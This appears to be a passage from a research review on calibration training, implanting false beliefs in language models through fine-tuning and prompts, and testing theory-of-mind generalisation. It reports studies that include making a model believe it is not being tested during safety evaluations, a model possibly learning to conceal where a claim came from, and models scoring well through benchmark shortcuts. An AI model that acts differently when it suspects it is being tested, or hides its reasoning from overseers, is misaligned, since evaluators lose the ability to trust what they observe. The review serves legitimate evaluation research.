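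Their remedies make a right answer worth more than a wrong one whatever the confidence. With a third of the Brier penalty, a right answer earns at least 2/3. Their other reward pays at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. It has two weights, one for the confidence bonus on right answers and one for the penalty on wrong ones. If both equal β, an honest model earns p + βp² on average, so even a 10% chance is worth more than 0.1. (If the weights differ, the best confidence to state is no longer exactly p.)

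Both remedies restored accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter model, but its calibration error was still about 0.3. RLCR's safety proof describes what the ideal model would do under the reward, but these results show that training may not reach that ideal. Developers should check accuracy as well as calibration, especially on hard questions.

### Habits from before the training

Reinforcement learning can reward a model only for what it does, including the confidence levels it states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open-weight models on a set of mathematics problems. For each model, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also tended to come with high confidence.

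Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for stating a particular confidence is proportional to π(u − J), where π is the probability that the model states it, u is the average reward for stating it, and J is the model's current average reward. If a model should say 30% but does so only once in 100 responses, the factor π makes the signal for 30% a hundred times weaker. The model may then learn to say 85% instead of 95% without ever learning to say 30%.

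This is roughly what happened when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model's calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did find a rise in AUROC, so the extent of the problem may depend on the model and the questions.

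Wang and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning, which they call CalibSFT, to widen the range of confidence levels the model gives before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, each right answer has a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The targets average 0.6, which is the model's success rate on that question. The researchers choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises using the whole scale. They train it on the target confidence for both right and wrong answers, but on the reasoning only for right ones.

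Adding CalibSFT before RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects, and accuracy improved slightly. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning worked less well on other subjects, where it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The fine-tuning seems to have given the model a wider range of confidence levels, while reinforcement learning seems to have taught it more about when to use them.

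### Choosing which answers to trust

People often want to know a model's confidence so they can accept its safer answers and check the rest. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measured the share of answers one could accept while keeping errors to 5%. For models trained on mathematics, the share was 0.8% of mathematics answers with RLCR and 42.4% with the paper's own method, CARE. For models trained on HotpotQA and tested on other datasets, it was 12.3% with RLCR and 23.6% with CARE.

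A figure as low as 0.8% does not mean that the model was nearly always wrong. If a model assigns 99% confidence to each of 300 answers and gets 270 right, the error rate in that group is 10%. A user who tolerates an error rate of only 5% can't accept any of them, because they all have the same confidence and she has no way to choose among them.

CARE pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence cutoff that would let a user accept the most answers without exceeding a chosen error rate. It then rewards right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it. It does this for several error rates and also rewards the model for using varied confidence levels.

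Over many attempts, a model gets its best average Brier score by stating its actual chance of being right, which may be anywhere between 0 and 1. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that scoring each answer alone pushes confidence towards 0 or 1, but this is true only of a single result. Damani and colleagues found that their RLCR model often stated confidences between 40% and 80% on HotpotQA. The problem is therefore more likely to be that training falls short of what the reward encourages than that the reward encourages the wrong thing. CARE's cutoffs reward a model for ranking its answers well, which does not by itself make a stated 80% mean an 80% chance of being right.

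### Training on what the model already knows

RLCR trains a model to report how likely its answers are to be right. Another approach is to choose training text that matches the knowledge the model already has. Fine-tuning on verified text can still cause problems, because a sentence can be true without the model having any basis for it. Suppose a training example gives the birth year of an obscure botanist who did not appear in the model's earlier training data. The model can reproduce the year only by memorising it, and it may also learn to give a precise year whenever someone asks about an obscure person.

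Developers could instead use the model's own text, in three steps:

1. The model generates text.
2. A probe reads the model's activations and judges which of the text is true.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the text that the probe accepted.

The selected text would probably contain more errors than verified text, because the probe would make mistakes. But if the probe mostly worked, the model would get less practice at stating things it has no basis for. Familiar wording might help too, since Irpan and colleagues found that Gemini became less accurate after training on another model's answers. Training on the model's own text without the probe would help separate the two effects.

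Tests across subject areas would help to show whether such training taught the model more than a set of facts. If training on one subject improved accuracy on another, the model couldn't merely have memorised the claims in its training text. These tests would be less informative about the probe, because a probe that tracked how often people make a claim could do well across subjects and still accept the claim about knuckles.

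KnowRL uses reinforcement learning to discourage a model from making claims beyond what it knows, and its benefits reportedly carried over to questions in Chinese. Changing the language is a useful test because it removes cues that depend on particular English words. However, a model can also make fewer false claims by refusing more questions, and a general habit of refusing would carry over to any language. Distinguishing this habit from a better sense of what the model knows would require knowing how many of the refused questions it could have answered.

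Damani and colleagues tested a simple reward for refusing, which gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model scores highest by refusing whenever its chance of being right is below one half. When they made the trained model answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. The model had learned whether its chance of being right was above or below one half, but little about how far above or below.

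### Knowledge or a prediction of the score

None of the rewards above depends on why an answer is right. A lucky guess and an answer that follows from good evidence both have z = 1. The traditional analysis of knowledge includes a justification condition to separate these cases.

Calibration training gives a model an indirect reason to distinguish guesses from well-supported answers. Guesses are wrong more often, so a model that can recognise when it is guessing will score higher by stating lower confidence. But a model can also predict whether it will be right without examining its reasons. It might learn that it usually gets questions about obscure people wrong. Sometimes a model can look calibrated with no self-knowledge. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, models got about 90% of questions right on a common-sense test, whatever their training. The model trained only for correctness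 stated 85% to 100% confidence on this test, as it did on all the others, so it appeared well calibrated by coincidence.

In the RLCR comparison, a second model read the question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07. A low error on familiar questions is therefore possible without any special access to the model that answered, though this doesn't show that RLCR models judge themselves in the same way. RLCR's clearer lead in AUROC on unfamiliar questions, 0.68 against 0.58, is better evidence that the RLCR model uses more than an outside reader can see.

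If a model's confidence levels were degrees of belief, the confidences it gives to different answers should also add up to no more than one when only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues tested this by having the RLCR model answer the same question many times. The totals were close to one on HotpotQA but exceeded one on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the totals for the model trained for correctness. The RLCR model could thus be highly confident of one answer in one attempt and of a contradictory answer in the next.

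Xuan and colleagues found that models also misjudge what justifies confidence. They measured a small Qwen model's average stated confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong with and without tools. On Natural Questions, this was 0.879 without search, 0.901 when the model could search, and 0.948 after reinforcement learning to search. On competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.968 without tools to 0.915 when the model could run Python programs and 0.868 after training to use them. They suggest the difference arises because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as a reason to believe its answer.

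Lee and Lee's RL-ARC tries to make the reward depend on the model's reasoning by asking for two confidences, one in the answer and one in the reasoning behind it. The model loses reward if the two differ when the answer is right, or if it was confident in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. RL-ARC reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on mathematics to 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and preserved more of its accuracy. But no part of the reward checks whether the reasoning is sound. The confidence in the reasoning that loses the least reward on average depends only on the confidence in the answer and the chance that the answer is right, so a model could choose it without judging the reasoning.

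One could test directly whether a model distinguishes a correct answer from a justified one by using answers that are right for bad reasons, such as a worked solution in which two mistakes cancel out. The tester would ask the model how likely the final answer is to be right, and then whether the solution establishes it. A model that understands justification should be able to answer "very likely" to the first question and "no" to the second. RLCR trains only the skill needed for the first question, estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

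Calibration training also covers only the model's own answers. After a user states the claim about knuckles, a well-calibrated model might give it a probability of 3% and still tell her that she doesn't believe it. The training questions in these experiments are about mathematics and general knowledge, so they give a model no practice in working out what someone else believes or knows.

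## What models learn from documents that call a claim false

Developers who want a model to handle false beliefs have to show it examples of them. Half of KaBLE's sentences are false, for instance, and training against sycophancy uses examples in which users endorse wrong answers. A model shown a text containing a false claim p can learn that somebody asserted, doubted or denied p, but it can also learn p itself. A careful reader of "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" learns that the myth exists without coming to believe it.

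When a document warns that its contents are false and then tells a false story, next-word prediction still trains the model to predict the story. It doesn't require the model to connect the story with the warning later, in a conversation where nobody repeats the warning.

### Warnings that made almost no difference

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from documents that call a claim false. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on the Python programming language. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. In a stronger version, they also put a warning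 before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for each claim. Then they asked each copy 50 questions, some designed to detect whether the model was only repeating its training text. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate (%) |
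|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4 |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9 |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3 |

The warnings prevented only about 4% of the rise in belief, and repeating them around every sentence gave a similar result. Yet the model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. So it could understand the warnings, but training on them did not teach it to reject the claims.

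Stating what actually happened, for instance that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more than warnings alone. It helped least with the more plausible claims.

Putting the negation in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", was the most effective change. Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents this way for two claims, and the belief rates were 0% and 7%. The 7% was for documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist when asked open-ended questions, but still tended to write "dentist" when completing a sentence about him. The documents had put his name next to dentistry so often that the model associated the two. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the training loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

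A likely reason for the difference is that a separate warning leaves the false sentences intact. Most sentences in the annotated documents are false when read alone, whereas "Sheeran did not win" is true without any surrounding text.

Other labels failed as badly as the warnings. The researchers tried four on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including statements that the story was fiction or that the claim had a 3% probability of being true. The average belief rate rose from 12% to over 97% with every label. The 3% result shows that a model can be trained on the right probability many times and still learn to assert the claim, which matters for anyone training a model's degrees of belief. The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 neglected negation.

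The same problem can occur with behaviour. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, with a warning not to respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B picked up the bad behaviour about as often as when it was trained without the warning, though some other models did not.

### Why training loses the warning

A model can learn to predict documents about a false claim well without believing the claim. Mayne and colleagues tested this with the smaller Qwen model and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the model on documents with repeated warnings that the claim was false and, at the same time, on the original model's answers to 150 questions about the claim, which the original model did not believe. The trained model still denied the eruption, and it predicted unseen documents of the same kind as well as a model trained on the documents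 alone (both had a loss of 1.12, down from 2.00).

When the researchers then dropped the 150 questions and continued training on the documents, the belief rate rose quickly. They conclude that models are biased towards representing the claim as true, since training moved away from a solution that rejected the claim but fitted the documents just as well. They don't know where the bias comes from.

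Readers of the paper objected that models read a great deal of fiction during pretraining, yet know that Harry Potter isn't real. The researchers answered that the web also contains many texts plainly describing Harry Potter as a series of books and films. In an experiment outside the paper, they mixed documents asserting a claim with an equal number that negated it within the sentence. One of them recalled that belief in the more far-fetched claims ended up near zero. If so, models may learn the truth in pretraining from direct statements of it rather than from labels saying that false versions are false.

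Others suspected that the training method caused the effect. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model, and trained on many documents about one claim. Changing the number of added parameters made little difference, but they had not tried training the whole model or spreading the documents through pretraining, either of which may weaken the effect.

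Retracted scientific papers provide a real-world test, because a retraction notice adds a warning to an otherwise unchanged text. In rough early checks, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but could identify the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. They did not pursue this further because models may also have been trained on the paper as it appeared before its retraction, or on news reports about it.

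### How to measure the depth of a belief

A model that says Ed Sheeran won the race might only be repeating a sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three ways to measure how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. After implanting the claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.
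- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text based on the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation** is whether the model's activations for the claim look like those for true sentences, as judged by a probe.

The measures resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, especially the condition that a belief should affect what the model does. But Slocum and colleagues don't require accuracy, because a belief can be both deep and false.

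Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors or false news from shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of the model on 40,000 artificial documents that treated it as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning, and Mayne and colleagues used a version of it. Slocum and colleagues compared it with asserting the claim in the prompt and with editing individual facts in the model's parameters.

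Editing facts directly did poorly throughout. Prompting did well on generality and led a standard probe to classify the false claims as true. But the prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged, while the models trained on documents usually kept them unless the claims were blatantly false. Generality and a standard probe therefore can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that only acts as if it does, so a researcher also needs to challenge the model.

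The trained models' beliefs were sometimes inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text. More reasoning did little to correct implanted claims. Qwen3-32B still affirmed its implanted claims after as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it rarely reversed its position partway through.

In a harder test of internal representation, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 more that it already knew. They trained each probe to separate true claims from false ones using 59 of the 60, then tested it on the one left out. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, so the model still represented those differently from true claims. But they missed all the false news from after the end of the model's training data, and three of the five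 false news items from before it. Even when a probe recognises a falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up odd features of the artificial documents, such as frequent use of words like "surprising".

### Treating the prompt as knowledge

A model told something false in its prompt often hedges, writing "according to the information provided" before giving an answer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used training to remove this hedging. They want to be able to give a model any false belief during a safety test, such as that it is not being tested, without training a new copy for each one.

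Researchers wrote about 10,000 false facts and generated documents that presented each one as true. Each training example had a fact in a marked section of the prompt, followed by a document about it, and the model learned to predict only the document. The researchers then put new false facts in the marked section and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

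The original model also sometimes answered in line with the facts, but it nearly always attributed them to the prompt. It distinguished "the prompt says p" from "p", and training taught it to treat the two as the same. This also happened with facts that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned a general way of treating what it read, not just a list of falsehoods. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, but the trend also held, at a lower level, on two public datasets.

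The resulting beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single fact. The model gave them up more easily when a user objected, although it used them nearly as often in estimates and causal reasoning, except for facts about events after its training data ended. Reinforcement learning made the model mention the prompt less, but the reward penalised such mentions directly, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before.

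The researchers therefore used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words the activations in a middle layer point towards. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt brought up words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained model, it brought up no more of these words than a true fact did. This suggests that the model no longer recognised the facts as false, although it can't rule out a form of disbelief that doesn't involve those words.

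### Beliefs that the training text never states

A model can also acquire a belief from text that rarely names it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set had about 343 reactions written from one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions in each set.

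The test described 96 new situations, each with six replies, one for each belief. Its questions covered immediate reactions and also matters absent from the training, such as rules for living, ways of coping and explanations of events. On five of these untrained kinds of question, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average before training. After training, they chose the trained belief's reply 31% to 41% of the time.

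The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable had as much factual knowledge as models trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable. But on questions that both could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. A developer might wrongly conclude from these refusals that the training had made the models better at identifying questions they can't answer.

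Llama 3.1 8B still shifted towards the trained belief when the reactions were attributed to somebody else, though by less. The shift was 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences were presented as the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam the most, but they also changed their judgements about themselves and about Jordan, who never appeared in the training.

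"Belief" may be too strong a word for some of these effects. When Wu, Li and colleagues corrected for Llama's preference for each reply regardless of the situation, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the questionnaire effect may therefore be a general preference for a certain kind of sentence. The change in answers to factual questions is harder to explain this way. The researchers did not test whether the beliefs survive contrary evidence.

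### The risk for training on false beliefs

These results mean that training a model on documents that call a claim false can make the model believe the claim. A developer who trains a model on documents debunking popular myths may end up with a model that repeats them, even if each document starts with a note saying that the myth is wrong. Testing whether the model understands such a note in its prompt would not reveal the problem.

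The risk depends on how often a claim appears. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible claims needed more documents. KaBLE has 13 short questions for each sentence, so one pass through it would be unlikely to persuade a model that the crusaders fought Buddhist rule. The risk is greater when many examples repeat the same misconception, or when developers train for many passes on claims the model finds plausible. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on a large set.

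Implanting even one falsehood may do wider damage. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including famous places in novels and names the researchers had invented. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the difference. The model trained on many facts, each with its own statement in the prompt, kept most of this ability.

### Precautions that researchers have tested

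Making warnings more prominent doesn't seem to help. Before Mayne and colleagues' study, Slocum and colleagues added disclaimers to their documents, including one that listed exactly which parts were false. The disclaimers reduced belief only in the blatantly false claims.

Putting the negation inside the sentence works much better, though models sometimes mishandle that too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example naming Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. The paper also introduces a training objective that requires a larger change in the answer when the model was more confident in its original one. This objective reduced these failures and harmed the model's general abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

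These experiments don't show what models learn from sentences like "You believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis", which appear in training examples about belief. The words "you believe that" are in the same sentence as the claim, as a negation would be, but they don't deny it. The results for Sam's thoughts suggest that attributing a claim to someone protects the model only partly. However, those thoughts were feelings about oneself, and the attribution came before the reaction rather than within a sentence about a fact. A reply that continues "but it doesn't" would at least add a direct denial.

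Another precaution is to put the false claim in the prompt and exclude the prompt from the training loss. In a short experiment left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message and trained the model to reply with the usual document. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. Presumably it could predict the document from that paragraph, so training did less to store the claim in its parameters.

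Slocum and colleagues had a similar success when they trained on conversations whose prompt set out the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. When tested without that prompt, the trained model did not believe the story. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend led the model to learn the story as part of a role. But the prompt also contained the whole story, so Mayne and colleagues' simpler explanation may be enough.

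This protection depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Sutradhar and Roger's training also put each claim in an unpenalised prompt. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model believed the claims only when they were in the prompt, but at the two higher rates it began to believe them without the prompt too.

Many of the methods in earlier sections put false claims mainly in the prompt. If a user's false statement is in the prompt and the model learns only to answer "yes" or "no", it gets little practice at producing the statement itself. Training on long replies that restate the claim carries more risk of teaching the model that the claim is true, and so does reinforcement learning if the model repeats the claim in reasoning that leads to a reward. None of these experiments directly measured this risk for belief training. A developer could measure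 it by asking the model about the false claims before and after training, with no user or story in the prompt.

### Teaching a model which sources to trust

Developers might also try to teach a model which texts to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this is possible in a simple setting. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on definitions made up of one of two random tags, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag, means that xyz is Cleopatra. The first stage of training also included questions about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". The answers always agreed with the definitions that had one tag and never with those that had the other.

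In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the model must have learned in the first stage how much to learn from definitions with each tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 training runs. It was greater in larger models and when the tag better predicted whether a definition was right.

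However, this effect depended on the order of the words in the definitions. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a tag it had never seen worked even better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain why.

Slocum and colleagues found little evidence that ordinary signs of credibility have a similar effect. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model believed the claims equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer.

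The difference may be that Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags helped the model predict other training text. A model that ignored the tags would have done worse on the questions. The warnings in Mayne and colleagues' documents did not help in this way, because no other training text depended on whether the story was true. A developer could supply such text by training on many labelled claims together with plain statements of the truth about each, and then test whether the labels work on new claims. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed to negative results, and think it may be worth repeating on a larger scale.

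## How to test whether the training generalises

A developer who has trained a model on questions about belief needs to test it on questions that differ from the training questions. She also needs to know how they differ, because a model can handle one kind of change and fail on another.

### Six kinds of change

Suppose the training questions have the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is a claim about history and the answer options are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". For the test, the developer could change at least six things.

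| What changes | Example of a test item |
|---|---|
| Wording | "In my opinion, p. Is that my opinion?" |
| Answer format | The same question without options, so that the model writes its own reply |
| Subject matter | The same question about a medical claim |
| Order of belief | "James believes that I believe that p. Does James believe that I believe that p?" |
| Task | A story in which a character misses a change, or a request for minutes recording who holds which opinion |
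| Language | The same question in Mandarin |

Changing only the answer format was enough to defeat the model that Sarangi and Salam trained on FANToM's two-option questions.

Success on a higher order of belief can also mislead, as it did with Hi-ToM, so the developer should test the easier orders too.

Changing the task often means moving from stating what someone believes to acting with that belief in mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that models which predict a person's mental state correctly don't always act accordingly. A model might correctly say that a colleague hasn't heard about a cancelled meeting and then write her an email that assumes she has.

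Translation raises its own problem, because verbs for belief imply different things in different languages. Mandarin speakers, for example, typically use the verb *yǐwéi* for beliefs they regard as mistaken. A translator who used it for "believe" would tell the model that p is false.

Making one change at a time shows which change causes a failure. The developer should then combine several changes, since real users' prompts will differ from the training data in many ways at once.

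A model can also fail a changed test for reasons unrelated to belief. The psychologist Tomer Ullman edited false-belief stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, for example by making a bag transparent. Models often missed the difference. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later research traced many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. A model that doesn't realise people can see through a transparent bag will get the character's belief wrong even if it reasons well about belief. Each story therefore needs a control question about the physical facts, such as "Can someone see what is in the bag without opening it?"

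### Whether a test is really new

Researchers usually call a test "held out" or "unseen" if they left it out of their own training. Sarangi and Salam held out OpenToM in this sense, but they started from Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had already trained on a great deal of text. OpenToM had been public for months when Alibaba released the model, so that text may have included some of the test's stories and answers. The model's score of 59% on OpenToM before the extra training gives little sign that it had memorised them, but Sarangi and Salam report no direct check.

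Earlier exposure to the test material can make the training look either less or more effective than it was. If the untrained model already remembers some answers, its starting score is too high, which hides part of the training's effect. If it has stored answers but rarely produces them in the required format, practice with the format may lead it to produce them, and the gain will look like transfer. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't distinguish this gain from real transfer.

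The classic stories are the most likely to appear in a model's training data, because psychologists introduced the false-belief task in 1983 and the web contains many retellings of Sally and her marble. A developer can write new stories after the date at which the training data ends, or have a program generate stories with new names and objects and keep them private. She can also edit an existing story to reverse the right answer, so that a remembered answer is wrong. Zhong and colleagues did this, but found that most of their trained model's remaining errors came from edits that had left the right answer unclear, so someone should check every edited story by hand.

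Tests of belief confirmation are unusual because they should ask new questions about claims the model already knows to be true or false. A model has to know that the crusaders did not fight Buddhist rule, for example, before a test can show whether that knowledge interferes with its answer about what the user believes. The developer should therefore check separately that the model knows whether each claim is true. Nguyen and Salim suggest also relating a model's errors to how often each claim appeared in its pretraining data, which nobody seems to have done for this task.

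### A test for belief confirmation

A good test contains questions on which a model that has learned a shortcut will give different answers from one that has learned the skill. Consider four policies that a model might follow after training:

- **Always yes** answers "yes" to everything.
- **Match the verb** answers "yes" if the verb in the question also appears in the statement, and "no" if it doesn't.
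- **Never fact-check** answers only from the prompt, and says "undeterminable" if the prompt doesn't settle the question.
- **Separate the questions** uses the prompt to answer questions about belief and its own knowledge to answer questions about fact.

The table gives each policy's answer to eight questions, with a cross beside each wrong answer. The model cannot check the claim about the key.

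| Question | Right answer | Always yes | Match the verb | Never fact-check | Separate the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? (p is true) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? (p is false) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? (p is true) | Yes | Yes | No ✗ | Undeterminable ✗ | Yes |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? (p is false) | No | Yes ✗ | No | Undeterminable ✗ | No |
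| I don't believe that p. Do I believe that p? | No | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | No | No |
| James believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Undeterminable | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
| James knows that the key is in the drawer. Is it there? | Yes | Yes | No ✗ | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that the key is in the drawer. Is it there? | Undeterminable | Yes ✗ | No ✗ | Undeterminable | Undeterminable |
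| **Score** | | 50% | 38% | 75% | 100% |

All four policies answer the confirmation questions in the first two rows correctly. Those questions would expose an untrained model that judges whether p is true, but they can't show what a trained model does instead. In Nguyen and Salim's experiments, an instruction not to fact-check greatly improved performance on confirmation questions, and training could produce the same improvement through any of the four policies.

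Two questions are enough to tell these policies apart. In the first, the user says she believes a true claim and asks whether it is true. The second is "I don't believe that p. Do I believe that p?" A model that always says "yes" passes only the first, and one that never fact-checks passes only the second. A model that matches the verb fails both, and one that separates what the user believes from what is true passes both.

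Nguyen and Salim suggest questions of mixed polarity as a test for future research, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" The answer "no" could mean "no, you don't" or "no, that's wrong, you do". Putting the negation in the statement instead avoids this ambiguity.

KaBLE accepts "undeterminable" as a correct answer when a model is asked to verify a false claim, so a model could get full marks on those questions by always giving that answer, without checking any facts. The developer should accept only "no" for claims she knows the model can recognise as false.

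The two questions about the key test whether the model treats "know" as factive. With ordinary claims, a model may answer "yes" after "James knows that p" because it learned in training that p is true. It can't have learned where James keeps his key, so it can get both questions right only by treating "knows" and "believes" differently.

A model might also learn a more elaborate shortcut, such as checking the claim whenever the question begins "Is it true", and otherwise saying "yes" unless the statement contains "don't". This shortcut would give the right answers for the first five rows of the table but fail the question about Mary. To make such rules harder to learn, the developer could leave the questions about Mary and the key out of the training data and use them only in the test. The training data would still need a balance of "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" answers.

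She should also count a claim as passed only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A model that always says "yes" gets 50% of the individual questions right, which sounds like partial success, but it passes 0% of the claims if each has a confirmation question, a verification question, the "don't believe" question and the one about Mary. This rule is strict, since a model that gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 66% of the claims (0.9⁴).

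A model can score well by responding the same way to every test item. *Mind the Gap* reports training models to step into a conversation when two speakers have misunderstood each other. One version stepped in on every test item and got an F1 score of 0.603, higher than any other model in the paper. Stepping in was right on 120 items and wrong on the other 158, which gives 2 × 120 / (278 + 120) = 0.603. The appendix lists a score of 0 for the same version in all three training runs and does not explain the difference.

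### Measuring transfer

To compare experiments, one can divide the gain on the out-of-distribution test by the gain on the in-distribution test. Let A₀ and A₁ be the in-distribution scores before and after training, and B₀ and B₁ the out-of-distribution scores. The transfer ratio is

T = (B₁ − B₀) / (A₁ − A₀).

A ratio of 1 means the model improved as much on the new test as on the familiar one. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio means the training made the model worse at the new test.

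Sarangi and Salam trained a model on Hi-ToM, and it gained 38.5 points on Hi-ToM and 0.7 on OpenToM, so T = 0.7 / 38.5, or about 0.02. Zhong and colleagues trained a model on ExploreToM with written reasoning, and it gained 32.3 points on ExploreToM but lost 8.3 on Hi-ToM, so T = −8.3 / 32.3, or about −0.26.

One can calculate the same ratio for other experiments. In the table, the flight and hotel figures come from Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian teaching of Gemma, the last row comes from Sarangi and Salam, and the two rows for models trained on OpenToM come from Zhong and colleagues.

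| Trained on | Tested on | In-distribution gain | Out-of-distribution gain | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 32.3 | −8.3 | −0.26 |
| Hi-ToM | OpenToM | 38.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 42.7 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 44.3 | 28.7 | 0.65 |
| Choosing flights | Choosing hotels | 39 | 29 | 0.74 |
| Hi-ToM, first to third order | Hi-ToM, fourth order | 31.4 | 60.0 | 1.91 |

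The training transferred far more to tests that came from the same dataset or had the same structure than to tests from a different dataset. A transfer ratio therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how the test differed from the training.

The Hi-ToM model that did best on the hardest questions has the highest ratio, probably because a shortcut works best on those questions. The ratio measures how far an improvement spread, whether or not it came from a shortcut. It is also unstable when the in-distribution gain is small. A model that gains one point on the in-distribution test and two on the new one has a ratio of 2, though both gains may be due to chance.

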